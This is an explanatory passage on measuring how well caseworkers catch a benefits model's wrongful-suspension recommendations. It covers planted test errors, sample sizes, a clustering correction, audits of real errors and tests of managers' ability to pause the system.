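Suppose caseworkers currently catch 50 per cent of planted errors, and the agency wants to know whether an exercise raises this to 70 per cent. It needs about 93 planted errors before the exercise and 93 after. This gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference in either direction when nothing has changed. At five planted errors a day, each period would take just under four working weeks. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, caseworkers already face about 24 real errors a day, so five more would hardly change the job.

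Those numbers are enough only for a simple before-and-after comparison. To show that trained offices improved by 20 points more than offices still waiting for training, the agency would need about 190 planted errors per group in each period, or roughly 750 in total. Detecting an 8-point difference would take several times as many.

The agency also needs more errors if a few reviewers handle them all, because twenty catches by one careful person are weaker evidence about the staff than one catch each by twenty people. A common correction multiplies the number of errors by

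1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of errors each person handles and ρ (rho) measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 for no more similar than anyone else's to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1 and each person handles five errors, the agency needs about 130 in each period instead of 93. If each handles twenty, it needs about 270. The correction can be smaller when the same people take part before and after, since lasting differences between them partly cancel out.

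Counting real mistakes would take much longer. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time and caseworkers catch half of its errors, 1 per cent of recommendations lead to wrongful suspensions. Catching 70 per cent would reduce this to 0.6 per cent. To detect that difference with the same reliability, the agency would have to investigate about 7,800 randomly chosen recommendations in each period. A smaller audit is still worthwhile because it can show whether the planted errors resemble the real errors that caseworkers miss.

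Managers need a different test, because they rarely see individual recommendations. Every few months, the agency could plant twelve invented claimants in one postcode, above its threshold of ten, and time how long someone authorised to pause the system takes to respond. A handful of such tests is too few for statistics, but even one can reveal a practical fault, such as an expired login for the night deputy.

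The agency should keep planting errors for at least a year, since a benefit that appears in March may be gone by autumn. If the catch rate drops again, managers will know roughly when to repeat the exercise. If trained offices do no better than offices still waiting for training after several hundred planted errors, the agency should consider cancelling the remaining sessions and giving caseworkers more than two minutes per file.
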